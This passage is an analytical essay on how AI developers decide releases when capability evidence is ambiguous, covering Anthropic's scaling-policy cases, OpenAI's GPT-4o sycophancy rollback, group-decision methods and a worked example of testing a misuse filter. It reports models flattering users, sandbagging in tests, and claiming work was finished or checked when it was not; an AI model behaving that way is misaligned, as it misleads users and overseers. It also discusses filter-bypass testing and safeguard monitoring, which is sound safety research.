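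OpenAI's framework covers part of the list. Its automated tests have "indicative thresholds", which are scores chosen in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a dangerous capability. Staff also choose how to measure each safeguard and what level it must reach. The framework sets a default for one kind of unclear evidence. If a model appears to be sandbagging, meaning that it performs worse in tests than it would in real use, testers must either overcome this or assume a cautious upper bound on its ability. The framework reserves no time for the slower expert studies that may follow the automated tests, and it sets no default if those studies are unclear too.

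Reserving time for tests is difficult because a fixed schedule can also lower their quality. Anthropic's first policy required a full round of tests every three months. In 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished one round three days late and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability. It extended the interval to six months so that testers would not have to rush. A team that leaves no time after the tests to deal with a surprising result will probably have the same problem.

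Both sides should sign and date the agreement before they see any results. Once people know the results, they can easily find a respectable argument for preferring the measure that favours them. Medical researchers register their trials in advance for the same reason.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives an example of a criterion written in advance. In February 2026 the company set a goal of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, a programme that pays people to find such weaknesses. It set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and promised to judge success by comparing the two sets of findings. In October it announced that it had met the goal, after comparing an automated system's findings with those from the bounties it ran between April and September. Having set the criterion in advance, Anthropic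 could not quietly replace the comparison with an easier one, though it still had some room for judgement because it graded itself on whether its findings were "more substantial in aggregate".

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet: a ten-day delay

Three decisions from 2025 show what companies did when their evidence was unclear. Anthropic made two of them under a rule it had adopted in October 2024. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), that rule required "an affirmative case" that a model was sufficiently far from a capability threshold. The burden of proof was therefore on those who wanted to release the model.

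In February 2025, five members of Anthropic's frontier red team, who look for a model's most dangerous abilities, were at a conference when they learned that a controlled trial had suggested the forthcoming Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help terrorists make biological weapons. According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, retelling an investigation by TIME, they ran back to a hotel room and studied the results for hours. They still could not tell whether the model was safe. Anthropic delayed the release by ten days.

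The company then released the model with its ordinary safeguards. Its system card reported that participants who planned how to acquire a biological weapon scored roughly twice as high with the model as without it. Anthropic had estimated that an improvement of less than 2.8 times would keep the added risk acceptable, and that an improvement of five times would add significant risk. The company was able to spend ten days on the question, which supports reserving time, although Hvylya's account does not explain what settled the team's doubts.

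Setting two thresholds was an honest way to admit uncertainty, but a company that does this also has to decide what happens when a result falls between them. Otherwise, the teams will argue about every such result.

### Claude Opus 4: stronger protections as a precaution

Three months later, Claude Opus 4 came closer to the lower line. According to its system card, people using the model in a similar trial scored 63% on average, and people with only the internet scored 25%, a ratio of about 2.5. The groups were small and each average had a margin of about 13 points, so the true ratio could easily have been above 2.8. Perrigo (2025) reported in *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic* that the model had been more effective than earlier ones at advising novices on producing biological weapons. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that such models might be able to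 help would-be terrorists.

Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out. It released the model in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), with stricter safeguards than it had used before. These included classifiers, separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. In its report on the safeguards, Anthropic wrote that, in testing, they substantially increased the time and skill needed to get harmful information out of the model.

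Under the written rule, the question was whether the company could make a convincing case that the model was far from the threshold. A result just under the threshold, with a wide margin of error, is not enough to make that case, so a product manager could not have justified an ordinary release just by pointing out that 2.5 is less than 2.8.

Later evidence has not shown clearly whether the precaution was necessary. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial the company had supported also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models exist by the time such trials finish. In September 2026 the company said Opus 4 had not been capable enough to meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous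 biological research, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*. But the 2025 precaution was mainly about novices, who need different help, so that statement does not settle whether the precaution was necessary.

### ChatGPT Agent: the same choice at OpenAI

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on its own computer. The company said at launch that it was treating the model as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It switched on the corresponding safeguards, including automated monitoring in which a fast classifier picked out conversations about biology and a second model checked whether the answers were dangerous.

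The framework did not require OpenAI to resolve the doubt in favor of caution, but it instructs staff to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even before any formal finding. That instruction helped make caution easier, since a company that has already built a safeguard can switch it on without missing its launch date.

Being cautious about Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent required little sacrifice. Both companies still released their products, and Anthropic later described the cost of its ASL-3 protections as reasonable. These decisions are good evidence that a company will add safeguards when in doubt, but much weaker evidence that it will give up a launch. Of the three decisions, only the one on Claude 3.7 Sonnet reportedly caused a delay, and it was short.

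### Why fixed thresholds go stale

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, set something close to a fixed standard, relying on tests chosen in advance and approved by the board. Within about a year, the company replaced this with the affirmative case. It reasoned that tests set in advance can miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warrants, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

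A quiz that separates models well one year may fail to separate them the next, when every model gets nearly full marks. If the written standard still depends on that quiz, the research team has to either call a model dangerous when it thinks the model is safe, or defend a pass it doesn't believe in.

Relying on judgement can make a decision subjective. By early 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It concluded that the model had not, but admitted that ruling this out took assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic had already planned for such doubt when it launched the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, by promising to write a report on the risk of sabotage for any clearly more capable model, whatever it concluded about the threshold. It published that report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February.

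### From version 2 to version 3

Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Under version 2, a model that crossed a threshold needed a particular standard of safeguards, and the company promised not to train or deploy models without adequate ones. Version 3 calls for "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. It also separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the industry.

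Anthropic expects to keep meeting its industry recommendation on weapons that novices might make with known methods. For AI that could automate research, it promises only several safety measures and says it cannot guarantee safety by acting alone. It commits to delaying a model mainly when it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparably capable one. In that case, it will wait until it has a strong argument that its model is safe. If all its rivals can make strong safety arguments, it promises to match or exceed their protections, and to delay if it has to.

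Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, because it could tell that models were approaching them but not whether they had passed them. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but ambiguous results persuade few people. Some of the safeguards for more capable models also looked impossible for one company to build. A report by the research organisation RAND describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the later standards to be easy to meet, but thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

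Competition was another reason. The original policy had required a temporary pause in training if the company's models outgrew its safety procedures. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Kaplan telling TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Competition explains why a company might accept more risk, but it is unrelated to whether thresholds are hard to measure. A company could have loosened its tests while keeping the promise to pause. The two changes came in one document, so it is hard to tell how much of the new flexibility was scientifically necessary.

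The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic now judges its own arguments: "They decide what is a good argument." Anyone who wants a launch badly enough can write a safety argument that convinces themselves. The old levels at least forced the company to either do something expensive or admit that it hadn't. He also points out that the policy doesn't require a model to pass a formal check before deployment, and that its commitments about competitors don't cover the most likely situation, in which a close rival has weaker safeguards. In an earlier post, thezvi credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly but argues that it broke promises that other people had relied on.

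Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and recommends that third parties eventually decide which arguments are adequate. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the policy's new version, sees an advantage in reports that do not automatically block anything, and thezvi agrees that this makes them more likely to be honest. However, an honest report only helps if the person reading it is willing to act on it.

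### Whether flexibility favours the stronger side

Inside a company, the product team usually has more power than the research team because it is responsible for revenue and the launch date. If the product team can change the standard of evidence after seeing the results, it may get the decision it wants even after losing the argument about the evidence.

According to its changelog, Anthropic narrowed a security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch of Opus 4 brought that standard into force. The standard had already excluded attacks by the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic reasoned that the danger came mainly from many people using an unprotected model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the filters than through theft. That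 argument may well be right, but because the change came so close to the launch, outsiders cannot tell whether the company changed its view of the threat or found the old standard too hard to meet in time.

Other changes are hard to classify as looser or stricter. Version 3.0 set a threshold for models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make new biological or chemical weapons, with damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) instead requires that the model be able to replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, but lowers the level of damage to one comparable to COVID-19. A model that gives experts a lot of help but can't replace such a specialist might meet the old threshold and not the new one.

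The threshold for automating AI research also changed. In February's version 3.0, a model crossed it by compressing two years of progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the rate of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity, which are different because twice the effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress. Anthropic chose the first meaning in April. By July it had added that models would also cross the threshold by replacing all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The April correction was useful because product and research staff reading the February version could have disagreed for weeks without noticing that they meant different things.

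Flexible standards can lead to caution too. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed the general release of new models by six weeks, as Johnson reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the filters against misuse did not yet meet the standard the company thought more capable models required, and that the delay could continue if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. This is evidence against the view that a company without fixed thresholds will always launch. But the decision depended on what the leadership found satisfactory, and more impatient leaders could have used the same freedom to launch.

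A company can avoid both stale tests and complete discretion by letting researchers replace a test whenever they find a better one, while deciding in advance who carries the burden of proof and what happens if the evidence is unclear. It could also let staff tighten a standard at once but apply a looser standard only to models whose testing has not yet begun. This rule would sometimes hold back a harmless model because of a bad test, so the company could allow exceptions if someone with no stake in the launch date approves them and the company publishes the standard's old wording beside the new.

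## Getting disagreement stated before the release meeting

Agreeing on a standard of evidence helps only if the people with doubts about a model state them before the company decides whether to release it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, although some of the company's testers had doubts. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

### The GPT-4o update

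The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of the company's two accounts, explains what staff knew before the launch.

Each kind of evidence measured something different. Offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, covered mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness, and the results mostly looked good. A failed safety test could stop the launch, but those tests dealt mainly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of people on the old one. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between pairs of answers and patterns of use, and the users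 who got the update seemed to like it. Experienced staff also spent a lot of time talking to the model, in what the company calls "vibe checks", and some reported that it "felt" slightly off.

None of the launch tests specifically tracked sycophancy. The A/B test was especially unlikely to expose it, because people often enjoy flattery and click accordingly. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as one of the rewards in training the update. Because the model had been trained partly to win approval, trial users' approval was weak evidence that its answers were good for them.

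Staff had to decide whether to hold back an update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers" when its results were otherwise good, and they launched it. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday they could see that the model's behaviour was wrong. They changed its standing instructions that night, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

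The testers' concern was overruled partly because a failed safety test could block a launch, while a remark about how the model felt was only something for the decision-maker to consider. The concern was also vague. Some testers worried about a change in tone and style, but nobody explicitly named sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. Researchers at the company were studying how models mirror their users and encourage emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. If a tester had written down three answers that seemed wrong and shown them to those researchers, someone could probably have built a rough test in an afternoon.

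OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out earlier the same week. In it, the company blamed too much reliance on short-term feedback and did not mention the testers. Readers learned only from the second account that anyone had objected. OpenAI has not said which teams the testers and the people who made the decision belonged to, so the dispute may not have been between research and product.

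Simon Willison (2025), a software developer, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B results over the vibe checks. OpenAI also said that launching was "the wrong call". Both judgements were made in hindsight, and nobody outside the company knows how often testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be fine. Suppose ten updates in 100 are bad, and testers object to eight of those and to 18 of the 90 good ones. Eight of the 26 updates they object to are then bad, or about three in ten, compared with only two of the other 74. An objection would be too unreliable to justify cancelling a launch, but it would easily justify a few more days of testing.

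OpenAI responded by promising to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the launch process and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. These are good changes, but testers still have to raise their concerns, preferably in more specific terms than saying the model feels off.

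### What only one person knows

Before the GPT-4o launch, the testers were uneasy, the researchers understood the risk, and other staff had the user data. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, in which the group has enough information to choose well but no member has enough alone.

Garold Stasser and William Titus demonstrated the problem in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). They asked groups of four students to choose one of three candidates for student president. The best candidate had eight good qualities and four bad ones. When every student read everything, 83% of the groups chose this candidate. In other groups, each student read about all four bad qualities but only two of the good ones, which differed from student to student. Those groups could have assembled the full list by talking, but fewer than a quarter chose the best candidate.

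This happens partly because a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. If each of four people has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to one of them comes up 30% of the time, while a fact known to all four comes up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). People also tend to judge new facts by the opinions they have already formed, so a fact that does come up may not change anyone's mind.

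The effect has held up well. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups and found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had full information. Most of these groups were strangers working for an hour on an invented problem, so colleagues who know each other's specialities may do better.

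Open disagreement helps groups make better decisions. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) gave 135 groups of three a hidden profile about four job applicants, a task in which members have to pool their information to identify the best one. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong favourite hardly ever found the best applicant. Groups whose members started with different favourites found the best applicant significantly more often, even when all those favourites were wrong, mainly because they discussed the case more intensely. A company therefore has a reason to find out who disagrees before the meeting, whichever side turns out to be right.

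### Written estimates made separately

The first method takes the least effort. A few days before the meeting, all participants read the same evidence and write down an estimate without consulting each other. The question has to be specific, such as the chance that somebody publishes a working way around the biology filter within 90 days of release. Each person adds their main reason and anything they know that colleagues may not. A coordinator then circulates the answers without names. The sides can wait until they have compared answers to break the estimate into parts.

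People need to write down their views separately because they adjust quickly to each other. Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students factual questions whose answers they could only guess, and let them revise their guesses over several rounds. When students saw other people's guesses, their own moved closer together and they grew more confident, but the group did not become more accurate. In a release meeting, the first senior person to name a figure can have the same effect on everyone who speaks afterwards.

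The RAND researchers Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed a longer version, the Delphi method, in the 1950s. Experts answer anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again. In an early trial, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cripple American arms production. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, but by the last round the highest was about twice the lowest. The trial showed that the method produces agreement, but not whether it produces accurate answers, because nobody could check the estimates.

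*The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), by Gene Rowe and George Wright, reviewed later studies that used questions with known answers. Delphi groups beat the simple average of separate estimates in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. They beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. However, David Gustafson and colleagues (1973) got the best estimates from people who wrote an answer, talked face to face and then wrote another. People who received written feedback but never talked did worst.

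For a release decision, the better choice seems to be for participants to write down their answers, discuss them, and then answer again in writing. The dozen colleagues involved can question each other about a test, which is hard to do through an anonymous summary. The coordinator should keep the first answers. If someone moves from 20% to 5%, the record should include the argument that changed their mind, because a change without a stated reason may just be conformity.

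Two rounds take each person an hour or so. Teams most often waste that hour by averaging the results. If nine people put a risk at 1% and one puts it at 40%, the average is about 5%, which none of them believes. The group should ask what the person at 40% knows, since that person may have run the decisive test or misread the question. Reading the same short summary makes estimates less independent, as it does with two signatories. In a small team, anonymity is limited because colleagues can often recognise each other's arguments.

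### Assuming that the release has failed

In a premortem, a method popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, the leader asks the group to imagine that the release has gone ahead and ended badly. Everyone spends a few minutes listing what went wrong. They take turns reading out one item until the lists are used up, and the group picks the items that call for a change to the plan. Colleagues who would feel disloyal criticising a launch can do so because the leader has told them to.

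Klein (2007) wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. In the study he cited, by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington (1989), people who treated an event as certain gave longer explanations with more specific incidents, but the researchers did not test whether the explanations were correct. Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) later asked nearly 180 students to assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than other ways of criticising it did. Lowering confidence is useful if people start out overconfident, as they often do before a launch, but lower confidence is not always more accurate.

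A premortem takes about an hour and produces a long list of failures with no indication of how likely each one is. A vivid story about a terrorist can distract the group from a dull one about a misconfigured server. The exercise also works badly if the executive who set the launch date runs it, or if it takes place the day before launch, when nobody can act on the list. Product staff can fairly ask for a second round in which the group assumes that the company delayed for three months and later regretted it, so that people put as much effort into imagining the harms of delay as the harms of release.

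### Written criticism and an assigned attacker

Once the research team has drafted its risk assessment, other staff can criticise it in writing. Anthropic asks colleagues to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and points that need more evidence, and the decision-makers receive these comments along with the risk report. If they received only the report, the research team could accept the criticisms it agreed with and leave out the rest, and the decision-makers would not see that anyone had disagreed.

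Circulating a draft takes several days and a lot of the authors' time, because comments are of little use unless the authors answer them. It fails most easily when the draft goes to many people and each assumes someone else has checked the difficult part. Then the authors get 40 comments on wording and none on the statistics. Assigning each section to two named readers largely prevents this.

A stronger version is to make someone responsible for criticising the assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 explains that specialists on biology, cybersecurity and AI research wrote up what the model could do, and a separate Alignment Stress Testing team criticised their report, then commented again on the final version. For a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also gave its stress-testing team the passages it had cut from the public risk report. Critics need that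 kind of access to challenge the evidence as well as the reasoning.

Experiments suggest that an assigned critic is less useful than a sincere one. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups that faced a real dissenter with groups that faced someone playing the part. The study used three kinds of role-player: one whose own opinion the group didn't know, one who agreed with the group, and one who held the view they had been told to argue. The real dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions than any of the three. A related 2001 study by Nemeth and other colleagues found that a role-player could make people think of more arguments for their existing opinion. People may feel that they have dealt with the objections after hearing someone role-play them.

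Groups tend to look for information that supports what they already prefer. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three and similarly found that including a member who really preferred another option reduced this tendency more than appointing a devil's advocate did.

An assigned critic still seems better than none. David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan (1986) compared groups that used a devil's advocate with groups that sought consensus. The groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations, but their members liked the experience less and were less willing to accept the result. That is a drawback for colleagues who have to work together on the next model.

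We can learn only a little from these experiments about a permanent team like Anthropic's. A student who argues an assigned position for half an hour has no evidence of their own, while a stress-testing team can spend weeks with the data and may come to hold real doubts. But if the team criticises every report and never changes a conclusion, authors will learn to treat its comments as a formality. A company should therefore first look for a competent person who actually disagrees with the draft and ask them to write the case against it. It should appoint someone without strong views only when it can't find one. Either way, making a proper case against a long assessment takes two or three skilled people a week or more, and they are often the same people who are needed to test the next model.

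### Stating the other side's case

As the last step before the meeting, each side writes a page stating the other's case, and the other side corrects the page until satisfied with it. A product lead might write that research staff want a delay because the filter failed on long conversations, where most misuse would happen. The researchers might reply that they would accept a release limited to short conversations, which nobody on the product side had realised.

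This step comes last because people must state their own positions before anybody can restate them fairly. It has less direct experimental support than the other methods, but it takes only two or three hours and quickly exposes misunderstandings. One risk is that a skilled writer can politely describe an argument well without giving it any weight. Dividing everybody into two sides is also risky. A security engineer who thinks both teams are worried about the wrong threat should write a separate page.

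### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

Anthropic has repeatedly asked its employees to assess its models. In early 2026, a model crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, called AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. By then, its models scored so high on most of the automated tests that those tests could no longer show they were far below the threshold. For Claude Opus 4.6, the company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 people.

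| Model | Staff surveyed | Answers that pointed to higher risk | Follow-up | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 18, mostly heavy users | 2 called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats | None described | 0 of 18 thought it had crossed the threshold |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16, from a wider range of jobs | 3 thought a replacement likely within three months; 2 thought it already possible | Those 5 people only | 0 of 16 |
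| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 18 | 1 thought it already a replacement; 4 gave it a 50% chance within three months | None | The original answers |

The first survey was the most thorough. Anthropic recruited mainly from the 30 heaviest internal users of its coding tool, and each participant spent more than two hours testing Opus 4.5 on their own work. The company would rule out the threshold if fewer than half of the participants thought the model could replace a junior researcher and their median estimate of its productivity boost was below threefold. Under that rule, eight of the 18 participants could have thought the model had crossed the threshold without changing the outcome.

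For Opus 4.6, Anthropic deliberately included lighter users of the model among its respondents, because heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate. It set no numerical standard in advance and asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to its tools and scaffolding, the software around a model that helps it carry out long tasks. Eleven people said this was unlikely and five rated it more likely. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It also reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

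There was good reason to ask, because several of the five had given inconsistent answers, such as calling the model a likely replacement for a researcher while doubting that it could handle a week-long task even with human help. People often misread survey questions, and a short conversation is the obvious way to find out what they meant. Anthropic also published the original figures of 11, three and two alongside the final result, so outsiders could see what had changed.

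METR examined the survey for its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and learned from Anthropic that one of the five people had never directly said that the threshold was not met, so the phrase "none of the participants" was inaccurate. After the follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50%, and one had not answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct its risk report.

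The greater problem is that Anthropic followed up only the answers that pointed to higher risk, which biases the count even if nobody feels pressured. Suppose four of 16 people really think that a model will qualify, but one of them ticks the wrong box, as do three of the other 12. Six people have now answered "likely". Talking to those six would remove the three mistakes and leave three people, while talking to all 16 would have found four.

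Pressure can add to the bias. An employee who gets a message asking whether they really meant "likely" can guess which answer is causing trouble, and defending an alarming opinion to a colleague is harder than ticking a box. METR had no reason to think the conversations put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries.

METR also criticised the questionnaire. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, they would all have been recorded as answering "unlikely". Staff read at the start of the form that it was one of the main inputs into deciding whether the model needed stricter protections, and the key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR recommended neutral wording, more participants and either an option for a very low chance, such as 1%, or a space for any percentage.

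METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and several months of public use had produced no sign of the model automating research. The survey's faults don't appear to have led to a wrong decision. They would matter more for a model closer to the threshold, where changing three or four answers could alter the outcome.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported the answers as given, without contacting anyone. It wrote that the numbers would probably fall after a clarifying conversation, as they had for the previous model, Opus 4.6. But the Opus 4.6 conversations included only people whose answers had room to fall, so they could hardly have had another result. Anthropic was more careful about claims from some staff, in the first weeks of internal use, that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions. When it investigated, each contribution looked smaller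 or different, and it acknowledged that checking only the positive claims introduced some selection bias.

A company can avoid these problems when following up a survey by asking everyone the same neutral question. The person asking should not know the original answer or be responsible for the launch. Participants should see the exact definition of the threshold again and write any new answer themselves, with a reason. The report should give both the original and the new numbers. At ten minutes each, 16 follow-ups would take less than three hours. In a much larger survey, the company could follow up only a random sample of all the answers.

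Anthropic has since put more weight on what its models do in daily work. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model, Anthropic says its most important reason for thinking the model can't replace its researchers is their extensive use of it. It supports this with mistakes found in a sample of 886 everyday uses. In 41 of them the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't. A colleague who disagrees can argue about a specific mistake much more easily than about the result of a poll. But the counts come from a search for failures. To judge whether the model could replace a researcher, Anthropic would also need to count how often the model did the work as well as a researcher would, and how often human researchers make the same mistakes.

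## Finding out what the two sides disagree about

When product and research staff compare the estimates they wrote separately, their overall figures can easily differ tenfold or more. Each figure combines several judgements, so the two sides rarely learn which judgement they dispute by arguing about the overall figures. A better method is to split the risk into factors that multiply together, have each side estimate every factor, and find the factor that accounts for most of the gap. The two sides can then test that factor. They are looking for a crux, which is a question whose answer would change at least one side's conclusion.

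### An invented example, worked in full

Suppose a company wants to release a model that could help criminals break into computer networks. The model's main safeguard is a filter that blocks requests for such help. Both teams have agreed to count the successful attacks that depend on the model's help, and to accept at most 0.5 a year, or one every two years. All the numbers here are invented.

| Factor | Product's estimate | Research's estimate | Ratio | Share of the gap |
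|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse attempts a year | 200 | 400 | 2 | 19% |
| Chance that an attempt passes the safeguard | 1% | 10% | 10 | 62% |
| Chance that a passed attempt succeeds | 5% | 10% | 2 | 19% |
| Successful attacks a year | 0.1 | 4 | 40 | 100% |

Product expects one successful attack in ten years, and research expects four every year. The last column shows how much each factor contributes to this 40-fold gap, using logarithms because the factors multiply. If the two estimates of a factor differ by a ratio *r* and the totals differ by a ratio *R*, the factor's share of the gap is ln *r* / ln *R*. The safeguard estimates differ by a ratio of 10, so the safeguard's share is ln 10 / ln 40, or 62%.

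On an ordinary scale, the shares would depend on the order of the corrections. If product starts from its own figures and changes only the pass rate to 10%, its total rises from 0.1 to 1, which closes 23% of the gap with research's total. If it changes the other two factors first, the same correction raises the total from 0.4 to 4 and closes 92% of the gap. On a logarithmic scale, the correction's share is the same in either order because it always multiplies the total by ten. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, use the same calculation to work out which factors make AI-assisted attacks more harmful than ordinary ones.

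A factor can account for much of the gap without affecting the decision, so each side should also try out the other's numbers. If product accepted research's pass rate for the safeguard, its total would be 1 success a year, which is over the limit. If research accepted product's, its total would be 0.4, which is under it. The safeguard is therefore a crux for both teams. Settling the other two factors, the number of criminals and their skill, wouldn't change either team's mind about the release. Product would still expect only 0.4 successes a year if it accepted research's figures for both, and research would still expect 1 if it accepted product's.

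The two teams write 300 test attacks together and run them against the filter. Nine get through, so both teams adopt a pass rate of 3%. Product's total becomes 0.3 and research's becomes 1.2. The gap has shrunk from 40-fold to fourfold, but the limit still falls between the two totals.

More testing of the same filter would probably not help. With nine passes in 300, the 95% range for the true rate is about 1.4% to 5.6%. Research would object even at 1.4%, where it would expect 0.55 successes a year, while product would accept any rate up to 5%. The remaining factors now matter more, because accepting research's figure for either one would raise product's total to 0.6. The teams could look for evidence on these factors, such as records of how often people tried to misuse earlier models.

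They could also improve the filter. With the research team's figures of 400 attempts and a 10% chance of success, the pass rate can be at most 1.25% (0.5 ÷ 40). A filter that meets this limit would satisfy both teams, even though they still disagree about the criminals. The limit may be the method's most useful result, because it gives the product team a specific engineering target instead of a general complaint that the model is unsafe.

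To support a claim, at 95% confidence, that no more than 1.25% of attempts get past the new filter, the filter would have to stop all of about 240 independent attempts. If the true rate were 1.25%, that would happen only about 5% of the time (0.9875²⁴⁰). If one attempt got through, the teams would need about 380 attempts to support the same claim. They should fix the number of attempts beforehand, since anyone who keeps rerunning the test will eventually get a clean run by luck.

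This test puts the product team at a disadvantage, because a filter with a true pass rate of 0.5%, comfortably within the limit, would have a clean run of 240 only 30% of the time. Product staff should therefore ask for a larger test that allows a few passes, or build a filter much better than the limit requires.

### Designing the test together

Nine passes settled the argument about the filter only because both teams had accepted the 300 attacks beforehand. If researchers had written them all, a product manager could have replied that real criminals are less skilful, and if product staff had, the researchers could have called the attacks too easy.

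Each team should write half of the attacks and be free to challenge the other half before the test begins. Someone outside both teams should then judge which attacks passed, without knowing who wrote them. The teams also need to agree before the test on what counts as a pass. A vague answer about network security may get through the filter without helping anyone, and the two sides will count it differently if they decide afterwards.

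Before the test, each side should write down the pass rate it would adopt if three, nine or 30 attacks got through, so that it is clear what would change its mind.

Careful wording also helps. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes instructions for a language model, which people could follow just as well. The model lists four to eight smaller questions that the main one depends on, picks out those that reasonable forecasters would disagree about, and states each as a neutral question of fact. It then writes two answers that directly contradict each other. Requiring a direct contradiction is useful because two teams can spend a long time repeating claims to each other that may both be true, such as "the filter stops most attacks" and "a determined attacker can get through".

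Teams that design a test together may settle for one that everyone accepts but that hardly matters. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes from a joint project between supporters of rival theories of consciousness, warns that such compromises can produce tests of a peripheral prediction. In a release dispute, both teams might agree to test single messages because they are easy to score, even though the researchers are mainly concerned about long conversations. The teams should be able to catch this by entering each possible result into each side's estimate. If no result would move either total across the limit, they have chosen the wrong test.

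### Why real attackers are not independent samples

The teams can count all 240 attempts only if each one reveals something new, as separate coin tosses do, and test attacks often don't. Suppose the teams use 24 methods of attack and write ten versions of each. If all the versions of a method pass or fail together, the teams have in effect made only 24 attempts, and a clean run rules out only pass rates above about 12%.

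Versions of the same method usually give partly correlated results. If each method has *m* versions whose results have correlation ρ, *n* attempts are equivalent to about *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ten versions and a correlation of one half, 240 attempts are equivalent to about 44, and if none succeeds, the test rules out only success rates above about 7%. Adding new methods therefore improves the test much more than rewording old ones.

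Real attackers are a harder problem because they learn which requests fail, change them and try again, and tell each other what works. Murray and colleagues point out that something similar happens within a single break-in, where an intruder who has found one way to move through a network can reuse it, making later steps more likely to succeed. An average pass rate describes the filter before anyone has found a reliable way around it, and afterwards nearly every attempt may pass.

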